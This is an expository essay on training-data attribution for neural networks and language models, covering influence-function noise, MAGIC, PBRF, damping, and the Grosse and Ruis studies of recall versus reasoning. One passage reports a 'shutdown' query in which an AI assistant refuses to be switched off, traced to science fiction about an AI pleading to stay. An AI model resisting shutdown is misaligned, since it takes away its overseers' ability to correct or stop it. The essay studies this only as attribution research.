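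In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) measured this noise in image classifiers small enough to retrain many times. They used 150 training images and 900 test images of handwritten digits, and 500 training images and 500 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. For each training image, they trained the model 10 times with the image and 10 times without it, and took five checkpoints from each run. They tested whether the image's effect on each test image could be distinguished from the noise.

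The effect of leaving out one training image usually could not be distinguished from the randomness of training. When the runs started from different random weights, the average p-value for the exact leave-one-out effect was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for CIFAR-10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. When only the order of the images varied, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487. The digits average rose again to 0.786 when the researchers replaced the two-layer network with a larger vision transformer. They describe reliable pairs of training and test images as rare, although most of their experiments contained some, and they advise trusting attribution only for such pairs.

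These are early results on tiny datasets, and they don't establish how many documents have reliable effects on a language model. One document among millions will usually have a smaller effect than one image among 150, but the only page that states an obscure fact may have a large one. The results also give a reason to distrust scores that look stable. In the same setting on the digits, the average p-value was 0.003 for a method called Grad-Cos and 0.331 for the exact effect. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the low p-values of Grad-Cos as overconfidence. Like TrackStar, Grad-Cos compares the directions of two gradients and discards their size.

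In the experiment they describe in most detail, no method's average scores correlated with the average leave-one-out effect. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, offer a more favourable explanation for such results. Removing one example from a large dataset changes the range of possible models only slightly, so detecting the change takes many training runs. A method can estimate that change well and still correlate poorly with the results of a few noisy retrainings. In their own small experiments, common attribution methods approximated the distribution of retrained models well.

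Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that a document's average effect is too narrow a measure of its influence, and propose comparing the whole distribution of outputs with and without the document. Suppose that every training run with a certain page gives an answer a probability of 0.5, and that without the page half the runs give it 0.9 and the other half 0.28. The average log-probability is about −0.69 in both cases, so the page has almost no average influence, even though removing it changes the answer's probability in every run. In a simple curve-fitting task, they found a data point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. A ranking by average influence would have placed that point too low.

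### One trained model or the training procedure

A document can have a weak average effect across many training runs but a strong effect on one particular model. The average measures how the document affects the models that this kind of training tends to produce, whereas a researcher may want to know how a particular model learned a painter's birthplace. Suppose the only page with the birthplace teaches it in one run out of ten, and adds 4 nats in that run. The average effect is 0.4 nats. In the model under study, however, the effect is either 4 nats or zero, and it is probably 4 if the model answers correctly.

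In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) divide the error of an attribution method into two parts. One is the gap between the prediction and the average result of retraining, which a better method can reduce. The other is the variation between runs on the same data, which no method can predict from the data alone. They remove the second part by fixing the starting weights and the order of the examples, so that the same data always produces the same model. The task is then to predict how that particular model would have turned out with different data.

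MAGIC works backwards through the training run to calculate how a small change in each example's weight would have affected every later step and the final output. This gives the exact derivative without approximating a Hessian. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets containing 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. The rank correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It was 0.97 for the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, where existing methods did no better than chance.

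Much of the weakness in earlier scores therefore came from the methods. But MAGIC's accuracy fell as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%, because a derivative describes only small changes. In the example with 100 copies, even an exact derivative gives each copy a score of 0.0001.

MAGIC is also hard to apply to pretraining. Each answer needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the Gemma test covered only fine-tuning data. The method requires smooth training, in which a slightly larger change to an example's weight has a slightly larger effect. Many standard training set-ups aren't smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom note that no method that adds up the scores of individual examples can predict the result well in those cases. One workaround is to start from a model already trained for a few hundred steps, but the scores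 then leave out the influence of the examples used in those steps.

### Noise in the tests of attribution methods

Random differences between training runs also make attribution methods look worse than they are. A common test, the linear datamodeling score, compares a method's predictions with the average outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data. Retraining takes so much compute that researchers can do it only a few times per subset, so the average is noisy.

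Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, calculate the effect on the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. If r is the variance due to chance divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and a researcher averages n retrainings per subset, then

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + r/n)

The median value of r was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on the question-answering task QNLI, and 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. On CIFAR-10, a method with a true correlation of 0.8 would appear to have a correlation of only 0.38 with one retraining per subset, and 0.62 with five. For GPT-2, the figures would be 0.68 and 0.77.

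Vary and colleagues use as few as two retrainings per subset to estimate the noise and correct for it. They make similar corrections for chance variation in the attribution scores and for the bias from using too few subsets. With the first correction, they could reproduce the usual five-retraining score using between a fifth and a half of the computation.

If noise makes a method's published score too low, a failed search by that method may be stronger evidence of inference than the score suggests. But this adjustment may be small for language models. With GPT-2, EK-FAC scores averaged over ten models had a rank correlation of 0.464 with the results of five retrainings per subset. Correcting for noise using the median noise ratio would raise this only to about 0.48. Most of the remaining error must come from other sources, such as EK-FAC's approximations or the large change made by retraining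 each model on only half the data.

Averaging attribution scores over several models brings them closer to a document's average effect on the training procedure, but not necessarily to its effect on one particular model. For a large language model there is usually only one finished model to study anyway.

### Networks that are not at a minimum

If training stops before the loss reaches a minimum, the weights would keep changing in further training even with the same documents, so a researcher who resumed training without one document would see the effect of the removal mixed with the effect of unfinished training. The PBRF, which Bae and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids this problem by using a different objective. Let θ₀ be the finished weights. As Choi and colleagues present it, the PBRF gives the weights θ that minimise

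average change in outputs from θ₀ + ε · loss(document, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term penalises changes in the model's outputs on the training data, measured by a Bregman divergence, which is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. For the usual loss of a language model, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The second term changes how much the document counts, with ε = −1/N for removal, and the third penalises movement away from the trained weights, θ₀. When ε is zero, θ₀ minimises the expression even if training stopped before converging, so any movement is due to the document.

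An influence score with a suitable curvature matrix estimates the PBRF only to first order, and the PBRF can itself differ from the true effect of retraining. The PBRF starts from a model that has already learned from the document and penalises any departure from that model, so it can miss the large reorganisations that Grosse and colleagues warned about. Nguyen and colleagues found such a gap. The scores they tested correlated with the effect of one additional training step on an example, but not with the effect of training from scratch without it.

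The second reason is that the score extrapolates in a straight line from the finished model. The example with a single copy isolates this error, because that model has reached its minimum and the PBRF without damping agrees exactly with retraining. Both give a loss of 3.93 nats, but the influence score is 0.49, an eighth of the true effect. Choi and colleagues measure only this error, because they use the PBRF as their ground truth.

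Mlodozeniec and colleagues give a more optimistic account of influence functions. They prove that differentiating through a training run gives a result that approaches the influence function, except in directions where the loss is completely flat. The proof allows the loss to have more than one minimum, but it assumes that training continues long enough, with shrinking steps, and settles at a local minimum. In a small regression task, the correlation between the two calculations reached about 90% late in training. Influence scores may therefore reflect the actual training run fairly well in networks that have nearly converged, but training of large language models often stops well before that point.

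The constant λ in the third term is the damping. In a direction where the curvature is h, the influence formula divides by h + λ instead of h. With λ = 0.01, the contribution from a direction with curvature 1 shrinks by about 1%, and the contribution from one with curvature 0.001 shrinks to one eleventh of its size. Damping therefore shrinks contributions most in the directions that the training data constrains least, and a document with a rare fact may well have its main effect in those directions.

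Suppose the single copy belongs to a corpus of a million documents and one weight controls only this answer. The curvature of the average loss for that weight is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, because almost no document affects it. Damping of 10⁻⁵ would cut the influence score from 0.49 to 0.02 nats. Damping of 10⁻⁸, the value Vary and colleagues used for EK-FAC, would cut it by only 2%. Real networks don't reserve a weight for each fact, so these figures show only that the choice of damping can matter a great deal for a rare source.

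### What better methods could change

| Cause of a weak signal | Effect on exact leave-one-out retraining | Effect on influence scores | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant copies | Makes the effect of each copy small | Makes each score small | Remove all the copies together and retrain |
| Cancellation within a group | Can make the group's effect small | Can make the group's total small | Score the documents separately |
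| Chance differences between runs | Hide small effects | Make scores vary between models | Average over more runs, or fix the randomness |
| Unfinished training | None, if every run follows the same schedule | Changes what the score estimates | Differentiate through the training run |
| Straight-line extrapolation | None | Can understate large effects | Retrain, or add higher-order terms for modest changes |
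| Damping | None | Shrinks contributions from flat directions | Use less damping, or differentiate through the training run |

Better methods could remove the last three causes, and MAGIC already removes unfinished training and damping when a run is small and smooth enough. Researchers can also eliminate chance differences by studying one model with fixed randomness. If they are studying the training procedure instead, the variation between runs is part of what they are measuring, and more runs make that measurement more precise without removing the variation.

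Even a perfect leave-one-out method would give a weak signal for a redundant source, because the true effect of removing one of 100 copies is 0.0001 nats. A researcher could instead divide the total effect among the copies using the Shapley value from game theory. Each copy would then receive 0.046 nats, so the total would be right but still spread over 100 documents. Removing all the copies at once would reveal the full 4.61 nats, but the researcher would first have to find them, including any paraphrases and translations.

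More accurate scores could still help researchers find the copies. If each of 100 copies has a true effect of 0.0001 nats and every unrelated document has an effect of 0.000001, an error-free method would rank all 100 copies at the top. A method with typical errors of 0.001 nats would mix them in with millions of unrelated documents. Reducing those errors could bring the copies back to the top, where a researcher would read them and recognise the answer, even though redundancy would still keep every score weak.

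## Influence in small and large models

The idea that larger language models draw on more abstract training text comes from a 2023 study by Grosse and colleagues, which also reported that influence came from many sequences rather than a handful. The two results rest on different measurements, and only the first compares models of different sizes, so combining them doesn't establish that models copy less and reason more as they grow.

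### Four models and ten million sequences

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. Each query paired a prompt with a completion, on topics ranging from simple facts to code, school mathematics and role-play. The candidate sources were 512-token sequences from the pretraining data.

Most of the computation went into calculating a gradient for every candidate, so the researchers compressed the query gradients until hundreds fitted in memory, then compared each training gradient with all of them. They estimated that for most queries, scanning about 5 million sequences would find ten matches as influential as the ten best from a word-overlap search. For most experiments they scanned at least 10 million sequences, or about 5 billion tokens, which was only a fraction of the corpus.

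The researchers checked the EK-FAC scores against the proximal Bregman response function on small regression and image datasets, and on the 810-million-weight model with five queries. EK-FAC did about as well as LiSSA, a slower iterative method, and better than a plain dot product of gradients. For a query that completes "Inflation is often measured using" with "the Consumer Price Index", 36 of EK-FAC's top 50 sequences contained relevant keywords, compared with 10 of the dot product's. The researchers didn't run this check on the larger models. The 52-billion-weight model also needed a further approximation to save memory, which reduced accuracy slightly when they tried it on the smallest model.

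### From shared phrases to shared themes

In the "trade" query, a user asks an AI assistant whether its helpfulness and harmlessness modules should trade favours. The assistant refuses, partly because this would encourage "a race to the bottom". The influential sequence that Grosse and colleagues show for the smallest model is a comment about parody and misinformation that happens to contain the same phrase. The one they show for the largest model is a passage about designing an AI agent's objectives so that the agent does no damage while exploring.

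In the "shutdown" query, an assistant refuses to be switched off. All of the smallest model's top 20 sequences shared short strings with the query, such as "continue existing", which appeared in an article about an Israeli government. The largest model's top sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a lonely computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another sequence described a man struggling to survive in a desert.

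The change was similar for mathematics and code. For a word problem about selling clips, the smallest model's example was a legal text about clips that secure an elevator car, while the largest model's top sequence was a solution to a trigonometry problem. For a binary search program with meaningless variable names, the largest model's matches included a binary search in another programming language.

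The researchers also tested influence across languages. For each model, they took the ten most influential English sequences for the shutdown query and for a query about what water is made of, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same sequences again. The scores for the translated queries were close to zero in the smallest model and rose with model size. Shared wording can hardly explain a high score, since a Korean answer has few words in common with an English page. But the test isn't fully independent of the earlier finding, because the smallest model's sequences for the shutdown query were mostly matches of English phrases, which had little chance of influencing a Korean answer.

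The change didn't occur for every query either. For simple factual queries, the 100 most influential sequences often contained the information needed for the answer at every model size. For famous quotations, they included near-identical passages for every model the researchers investigated.

Most of this evidence comes from people reading the top sequences, because the study has no numerical measure of abstraction. Crowdworkers summarised six top sequences per model for seven queries and judged a majority relevant. For an arithmetic question about babysitting pay, the smallest model's list consisted of an article on German politics and five pieces of code. The largest model's list included two sets of arithmetic problems, but also French translations of plumbing phrases.

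### How far the influence spread

Abstract influence needn't be diffuse. For example, a single essay on the will to survive might dominate the scores for the shutdown query.

Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence in the 22-billion-weight model, depending on the query. If every sequence had been equally influential, the top 1% would have accounted for 1%. Influence was therefore quite concentrated in relative terms, although 1% of the 5 million sequences scanned is still 50,000.

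In the 52-billion-parameter model, influence scores above 0.1 nats were rare across the eight queries the researchers plotted, and none exceeded 1 nat. The completions carried much more than 1 nat of information, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned them from many training sequences together.

The paper does not show that influence becomes more diffuse as models grow. It gives the share of influence held by the top 1% for only one model. It plots the highest influence scores only for the largest model, where they roughly follow a power law, and reports that the smaller models show the same pattern. The closest comparison across sizes is in the crowdworkers' material, which lists the top scores for seven queries at three model sizes.

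| Query | Highest score with 810 million weights, in nats | With 6.4 billion | With 52 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a bullet fired into the sky goes | 0.366 | 0.454 | 0.061 |
| Frodo's journey to Mount Doom | 0.409 | 0.715 | 0.119 |
| How economists measure inflation | 0.190 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
| First president of the United States | 0.107 | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Babysitting pay | 9.924 | 0.456 | 0.375 |
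| Binary search | 0.277 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| Trade between modules | 0.790 | 0.637 | 0.126 |

The largest model has the lowest top score for all seven queries, so its signals are weaker in absolute terms, though not necessarily more diffuse. The answer may be more predictable for a larger model, which leaves less information for any document to add. The extra approximation used for the largest model could also have affected its scores. Top scores don't fall steadily with model size, since they rose between the two smaller models for three of the seven queries.

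In the largest model, the question about the first president has the lowest top score, and the babysitting arithmetic problem has the highest. If weak scores marked inferred answers, one would expect the opposite, since the model must have read the president's name many times. The comparison is rough because "George Washington" is a short, predictable completion, while the arithmetic answer is a long worked solution.

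### How the researchers' choices affect the results

Discarding negative scores, as the measure of concentration did, can make influence look much more diffuse. Suppose one sequence scores 1 nat, 500 others score 0.01 each, and another 500 score −0.01 each. The small scores cancel out, so the first sequence accounts for the entire net total of 1 nat. But the positive scores alone add up to 6 nats, so the first sequence appears to hold only 17% of the influence.

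The researchers also skipped sequences whose influence came from very few tokens. For each sequence, they took the square root of the sum of the squared token influences and divided it by the sum of the absolute influences. They treated the sequence as spurious if this ratio exceeded 2/3. The ratio is 1 when a single token has all the influence, 0.71 when two tokens share it equally, and 0.58 when three do.

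This rule could exclude direct sources of short facts. If a page's influence on the answer comes equally from the two tokens of "George Washington" and from no others, its ratio is 0.71 and the rule excludes it. Grosse and colleagues leave open whether such sparse sequences reflect an error in the algorithm or a real pattern. For the inflation query, the passage they show for the smallest model scored 0.122, although six others scored higher, between 0.151 and 0.190. They presumably rejected all six as too sparse, yet one contained the words "Inflation, measured by the Consumer Price".

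Some searches considered only the 10,000 sequences with the greatest word overlap with the query. The researchers relied mainly on unfiltered scans because this filter favours literal matches and hides abstract ones. That bias can't have produced the abstract matches in the largest model.

The assistant's answers also came from a fine-tuned model larger than any of the four in the study. The scores therefore concern how pretraining could make such an answer available, not why the assistant gave it. This matters most for the smallest model, which might never have produced some of the answers. Its score of 9.924 for the article on German politics implies that one more copy of the article would make the babysitting solution about 20,000 times more probable, which is hard to believe. The contrast between phrases and themes may arise partly because the smallest model can't do the task and a larger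 one can.

### Why an abstract match doesn't rule out a direct source

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023), the company's summary of the study, presents the diffuse influence as evidence that outputs don't result from pure memorisation. It argues that each training sequence has much less influence than the information in a typical sentence, so the model doesn't seem to recite individual examples token by token. This is a narrower claim than novel inference, because the model could still be recalling material from many documents or recalling a fact in different words.

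The evidence against word-for-word copying is fairly good. Grosse and colleagues looked through the assistant's answers using the word-overlap filter, which should favour copied text. Apart from famous quotations and prompts designed to elicit memorised passages, they found no clear case in which the model had copied a sentence or a paragraph's flow of ideas. They also tested whether their unfiltered scans could detect memorisation, and for each of six famous passages, the top sequences contained the exact text.

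Six successes out of six are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 61%. At that rate, a failed search would favour inference by a factor of at most 2.5. Famous passages are also an easy test, because even a small sample of the corpus is likely to contain copies of them. If the scan covered 1% of the corpus, it would have a 63% chance of including at least one of 100 randomly scattered copies, but only a 1% chance of including a page that occurs once.

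These tests also showed that a direct source can have a weak signal. For the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top sequence in the largest model quoted the sentence in full but scored only 0.009 nats, while a passage from the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452. A score below 1 also doesn't prove that an answer had many sources. In the earlier example with a single copy, the only source scored 0.49 nats, although removing it lowered the answer's log-probability by 3.93 nats.

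An experiment by Grosse and colleagues shows most directly that a training corpus can contain both a direct source for an answer and text that shares only its theme. They recalculated the influence scores for the inflation query using only some of the largest model's layers. With the upper third, the top sequence explained that the Consumer Price Index measures retail inflation in India. With the middle third, it discussed the trade deficit, personal income and consumer confidence without mentioning the index. The corpus and the answer were the same in both cases, so a researcher who saw only the second result might have concluded that the model had worked out the answer from general economic text.

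A direct source can also get a low influence score because of its word order. The researchers wrote artificial training sequences about a fictional president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia, and scored them against a query that gives the office and asks for the name. Sequences that gave the office before the name had consistently high influence. When the name came first, the influence fell sharply, and deleting the office did not change it further, so the remaining influence seemed to come from the name alone. For a translation query, reversing the order of the English and Mandarin text in one sequence cut its score from 0.116 to 0.030.

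A page can contain the answer and still have an influence score close to zero because it gives the facts in a different order from the query. Grosse and colleagues caution that this result is about influence functions, and that full training might let a model generalise across word orders in ways the scores don't capture.

The cross-language result shows that larger models transfer information between texts with different wording, but recall can also involve such transfer. If a model learns from an English page that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen, and later states this in Korean, it has recalled the fact. The English page is a direct source even though it shares almost no words with the Korean answer.

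Another reason the role-play queries are poor evidence of novel inference is that a refusal to be shut down can't be correct or incorrect. Grosse and colleagues interpret this behaviour as imitation, at a high level of abstraction, of science fiction and articles about dangerous AI. They found no influential sequences about complex planning and took this as weak evidence against planning, but they acknowledge that a model with real planning abilities might have learned them from so many examples that none ranked among the most influential.

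In the largest model, influence on memorised quotations and simple facts was concentrated in the upper layers, while influence on mathematics, code and translation was concentrated in the middle layers. This difference may distinguish recall from inference better than the size or spread of the scores. If the pattern held for answers whose origin researchers already knew, the layers could provide independent evidence. But the smallest model showed no clear pattern for mathematics and code.

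### Do small and large models respond to the same data?

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) found that a change in the training data usually affects small and large language models in much the same way. If larger models learned from different text than small ones, the effects should differ. The researchers trained models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten datasets. Six datasets came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. For each of six test sets, the researchers measured whether the datasets that gave a small model a low loss did the same for the largest model.

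The small models' losses generally correlated strongly with the largest model's, even for a model with 57 million weights trained with 175 times less computing. For the smallest model, trained with 370 times less, the correlation was still high on four test sets but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of questions and answers. On some tests, small models that did no better than guessing still responded to changes in the training data much as the largest model did. The agreement was less reliable for individual questions, particularly in SQuAD.

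These results don't contradict the trend towards abstraction. Khaddaj and colleagues changed whole datasets, whereas Grosse and colleagues ranked individual sequences. Adding Wikipedia to the training data might help a small model through shared phrases and a large one through shared themes, lowering the loss of both. The largest language model Khaddaj and colleagues studied was also slightly smaller than the smallest one Grosse and colleagues studied.

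Khaddaj and colleagues compared the influence of individual examples, but only in image classifiers. They used TRAK scores from small networks to predict how the largest network would respond to changes in its training data. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score, which measures how accurate these predictions are, fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with networks 1,000 times smaller. The most helpful and most harmful images were also largely the same across network sizes. This is some evidence that the kind of example that matters does not generally change as networks grow. But even the best score was low, so the method could have missed real differences, and the researchers warn that better methods might behave differently.

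A recent study by Sindlinger and colleagues partly supports the trend towards abstraction. They trained small GPT-2 models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens and studied how the models learned grammar. For the rule that governs which noun a word such as "herself" can refer to, the influential examples included more related structures as scale increased. They consider this consistent with the findings of Grosse and colleagues, but expect less change for rules that a model can reduce to a simple pattern. They are unsure whether their results hold for larger models or other architectures.

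*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, used a model with only 67 million weights. To validate their method, the researchers trained 270 models with different groups of data removed, which would not have been feasible at a larger scale. They suggest that the method may still work for larger models because training data tends to affect small and large models in correlated ways. But, citing Grosse and colleagues, they expect that the influential sentences might be different in larger models.

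Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison on open models with billions of weights. Ruis and colleagues come closest, with models of 7 billion and 35 billion weights, but they compared reasoning with factual recall and used partly different questions for each model. A direct test of whether influence becomes more diffuse with scale would use the same questions for every model, keep only those that all the models answer correctly, and report the share of influence held by the most influential documents at each size. To connect the result to inference, researchers would also have to search the whole corpus for direct sources.

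## Influence on reasoning compared with influence on factual recall

The fullest case for reading attribution patterns as a sign of generalisation comes from the study by Ruis and colleagues, which compared reasoning with factual recall in the same models. In the blog post, Ruis writes that she expected the models to retrieve answers to individual steps of a calculation. The results persuaded her that the models apply procedures learned from many documents containing similar reasoning. The better evidence for this is the study's finding that the same documents influence the models' answers to many different questions, though readers often cite the absence of answers from the influential documents.

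### Questions, controls and documents

The two models were versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each answered 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Twenty of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of the line through two points and were the same for both models. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and linear equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The researchers kept the tasks easy because they wanted ones on which a model scored at least 80% in a larger trial. The arithmetic problems used numbers from 0 to 20, and no answer was a fraction.

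Each model also answered 20 control questions that resembled the others but stated the answer. One says that the tallest mountain on a planet called Zog is Wirtu, at 29,029 feet, and then asks for the mountain's name and height. Another says that a line has a slope of −22 and asks for its slope. If a pattern appears for the reasoning questions but not for the controls, wording alone is less likely to explain it.

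The researchers sampled 5 million documents by taking six, each 512 tokens long, from every batch of pretraining data. They used EK-FAC to score every document's influence on each complete reply, including the working.

They also checked whether such scores predict accuracy. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, they removed the 2,000 most influential ones and repeated the fine-tuning. The retrained model answered 38% of the test questions correctly, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 examples at random. This supports the method for fine-tuning data, but the same test on pretraining data would have taken too much compute.

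### Weaker influence that is also more concentrated

For both models, documents usually had less influence per nat of information on reasoning replies than on factual ones. The total influence also varied less across reasoning questions than across factual ones. Ruis and colleagues explain this difference in variability by the rarity of pages relevant to a given factual question. The total for a question about the Beinecke Library may depend heavily on whether the sample includes a page about the library, whereas any large sample will include some arithmetic.

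The gap between factual and reasoning questions was wider in the larger model. On the same factual question, 81% of the 50,000 highest scores were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model, by an average factor of 1.9. For reasoning questions, the figures were 54% and 1.3. Grosse and colleagues found the lowest top scores in their largest model, but they didn't divide the scores by the information in the answer.

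The control questions make these results harder to interpret. Influence on them was also stronger and more variable than on the reasoning questions, even though a model can answer the Zog question by copying from the prompt. Strong influence therefore isn't specific to recall from training data. Reply length could explain part of the difference. A score per nat averages over the whole reply, so a single word can dominate the score of a one-sentence reply but has less effect on the score of a worked solution.

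In the larger model, influence on reasoning was weaker than influence on factual recall but slightly more concentrated at the top of the ranking. Among correct answers, the score of the document at rank r fell roughly as r^−0.36 for reasoning and r^−0.32 for facts. On these fits, the 500th document's score is about 11% of the first document's for reasoning and 14% for facts. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it counts against the idea that reasoning draws on a wider range of documents than recall. In the smaller model, the exponents were −0.36 for reasoning and −0.34 for facts, and the difference disappeared when the researchers included wrong answers.

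Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it. If so, relevant pages would continue further down the rankings for factual questions, making the slopes of those rankings shallower. As support, they note that answers to factual questions often appeared several times among the most influential documents. For the question about the world's tallest mountain, pages with the answer ranked 1st, 4th, 6th and 7th.

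The researchers also warn that the difference could be noise. The steepest ranking was for a question about the slope of the line through (41, 23) and (18, 92). Its top document was a page about a 1946 lunar eclipse over the island of Rawaki. No other question had an unrelated document in first place, but irrelevant documents appeared more often in the larger model's rankings than in the smaller one's. However, the researchers note that noise should affect factual and slope questions alike, so it doesn't easily explain a difference between them.

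### Where the answers ranked

Before looking for answers, the researchers divided each document's score by the size of its gradient, which reduces the number of irrelevant documents near the top of the ranking. They then used Command R+, a more capable Cohere model, to search the top 500 documents for each question, and checked its findings by hand. Among the questions answered correctly, the search found the answer for 55% and 30% of the factual questions, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the reasoning questions.

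The search was stricter for reasoning because every step had to appear somewhere in the top 500, while a fact needed only one document. If each step independently had a 55% chance of appearing, the search would find both steps of a sum 30% of the time and all three steps of a slope calculation 17% of the time. Both figures are well above 7.4%, so the stricter standard alone doesn't explain the gap.

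But an answer can rank in the top 500 only if the sample contains it. The researchers therefore searched part of the sample by keyword. For 13 of the 20 sums, they found documents that stated a step but ranked outside the top 500. For one sum they found both steps, in documents ranked 896,542nd and 4,997,351st out of 5 million.

The keyword search found only three such steps for slopes and linear equations. This matters for the larger model, whose questions included no sums. The researchers found only seven documents with steps for its questions, four of which ranked in the top 1,000. The sample may have contained few answers to these questions, so the model's 0% rate is poor evidence that answers in its training data did not influence it.

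The smaller model provides a better test. The researchers found 43 documents with steps for its reasoning questions, and 9 of them (21%) ranked in the top 1,000. They found 73 documents with answers to its factual questions, and 35 of them (48%) ranked in the top 1,000. Both percentages are probably too high because the researchers searched the top of the rankings more thoroughly. Even so, they suggest that documents with a reasoning step reach the top 1,000 less often than documents with a factual answer.

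The cut-off also affects what counts as a missing source. For (5 + 4) × 2, a forum post about a number puzzle contained 5 + 4 = 9 and ranked 2,140th, which is outside the top 500 but within the top 0.05% of the sample.

A document's high rank also does not prove that the model used the step it contains. A worksheet containing 5 − 3 = 2 ranked second for (5 − 3) × 12, but it was also in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic problems, so its influence probably came from its worked solutions in general. By contrast, a pest-control page saying that housefly larvae are called maggots ranked sixth for the larger model on the question about them and was not in the top ten for any other question.

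### The same documents across different questions

Ruis and colleagues tested whether questions drew on the same material by correlating the scores of pairs of questions across all 5 million documents. They then counted how many pairs of the same type were more highly correlated than any pair that matched a question of that type with one of a different type.

| Model | Type of question | Pairs above the highest correlation with another kind | Share |
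|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | Sums | 84 of 190 | 44% |
| 7 billion weights | Slopes | 120 of 190 | 63% |
| 7 billion weights | Facts | 5 of 780 | 0.6% |
| 35 billion weights | Linear equations | 34 of 190 | 18% |
| 35 billion weights | Slopes | 138 of 190 | 73% |
| 35 billion weights | Facts | 0 of 780 | 0% |

In the smaller model, the average correlation was 0.32 between slope questions and 0.06 between factual ones. Some pairs of reasoning questions reached 0.96. Different types of reasoning didn't generally correlate, so the study offers no evidence that a document about linear equations helps a model calculate slopes.

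The influence formula shows what such a correlation measures. Let q₁ and q₂ be the gradients of two replies, and let C be the covariance of the document gradients. Across documents, the covariance of the two sets of scores is

(1/N²) · q₁ᵀ H⁻¹ C H⁻¹ q₂

In a language model that fits its data well, C is roughly equal to H. The correlation is then approximately

q₁ᵀ H⁻¹ q₂ / √(q₁ᵀ H⁻¹ q₁ · q₂ᵀ H⁻¹ q₂)

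No individual document appears in this expression. The correlation measures how far the same changes to the weights would make both replies more likely. It is high when two replies depend on the same method of calculation, but also when they share a layout.

Both seem to matter. Two slope replies from the larger model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two slope replies from the smaller model that gave the same answer, −22, but used different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. The highest correlation among the controls was 0.38, between identically worded questions about children on a bus and marbles in a jar.

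Identical wording was therefore not enough to produce a correlation of 0.9 in the controls, but their replies were much shorter than the slope replies and had less layout in common. Shared vocabulary was not enough either, since the reply to the control about a slope of −22 also mentioned dividing the change in y by the change in x, yet that control had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. For linear equations, the researchers accept that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation.

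For the 36 questions that both models answered, the average correlation between their scores was 0.02. It was only 0.19 for the question about the capital of Belgium, although both models gave exactly the same reply. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the larger model relies on very different data. Errors in the scores of individual documents could also explain the low correlations, since Khaddaj and colleagues found that changes to whole datasets affect small and large models similarly. High correlations between questions within one model don't rule out such errors, because an inaccurate estimate of the curvature would distort the scores for both questions in much the same way.

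The text of the influential documents provides evidence beyond the correlations. Pages that show how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. The researchers identified 20 such pages, 7 with code and 13 with equations. One contained a JavaScript function that calculates (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁) for any two points. A page like this gives the rule that a model needs for all the slope questions without stating the answer to any particular one.

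The types of source also differed. Pages from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, were 50 times as common among the smaller model's top 50 documents for reasoning as in the pretraining data, and 62 times as common among the larger model's. Among the top documents for facts, Wikipedia was five times as common as in the pretraining data for the smaller model and six times for the larger. Code was unusually common among the top documents for reasoning, but also among the documents that made the replies less probable and those that influenced the controls, so its presence near the top isn't specific to useful influence on reasoning.

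### Rare documents outside the sample

Ruis and colleagues themselves raise the opposite explanation of their results. For each reasoning question, the model might rely on a few decisive documents that are too rare to appear in the sample. The researchers would then have scored only documents with little influence.

Sampling could easily produce this result. Suppose each of the 60 different reasoning questions depends on a single page and the sample contains one document in a thousand. The sample would then have a 94% chance of including none of the 60 pages.

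The researchers reply that the influential documents they found were clearly relevant, and that the sample contained many answers that didn't rank highly. This reply works well for the sums, because a model that relied on pages stating the steps should have relied on at least some of those in the sample. It is less convincing for slopes and linear equations, because the researchers found so few steps for them.

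They also point to the correlations between questions, which show that questions of the same type have something in common. But a page outside the sample could add its own influence without changing the scores of the documents inside it. The correlation does limit how much the replies can differ, since at 0.9 one question's scores explain 81% of the variation in the other's, leaving 19% for anything specific to either question. An answer that depended on its own rare page might fall within that 19%.

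Their remaining reply is that the control questions don't show the same patterns. This makes it less likely that wording caused the results, but it doesn't show what the sample left out.

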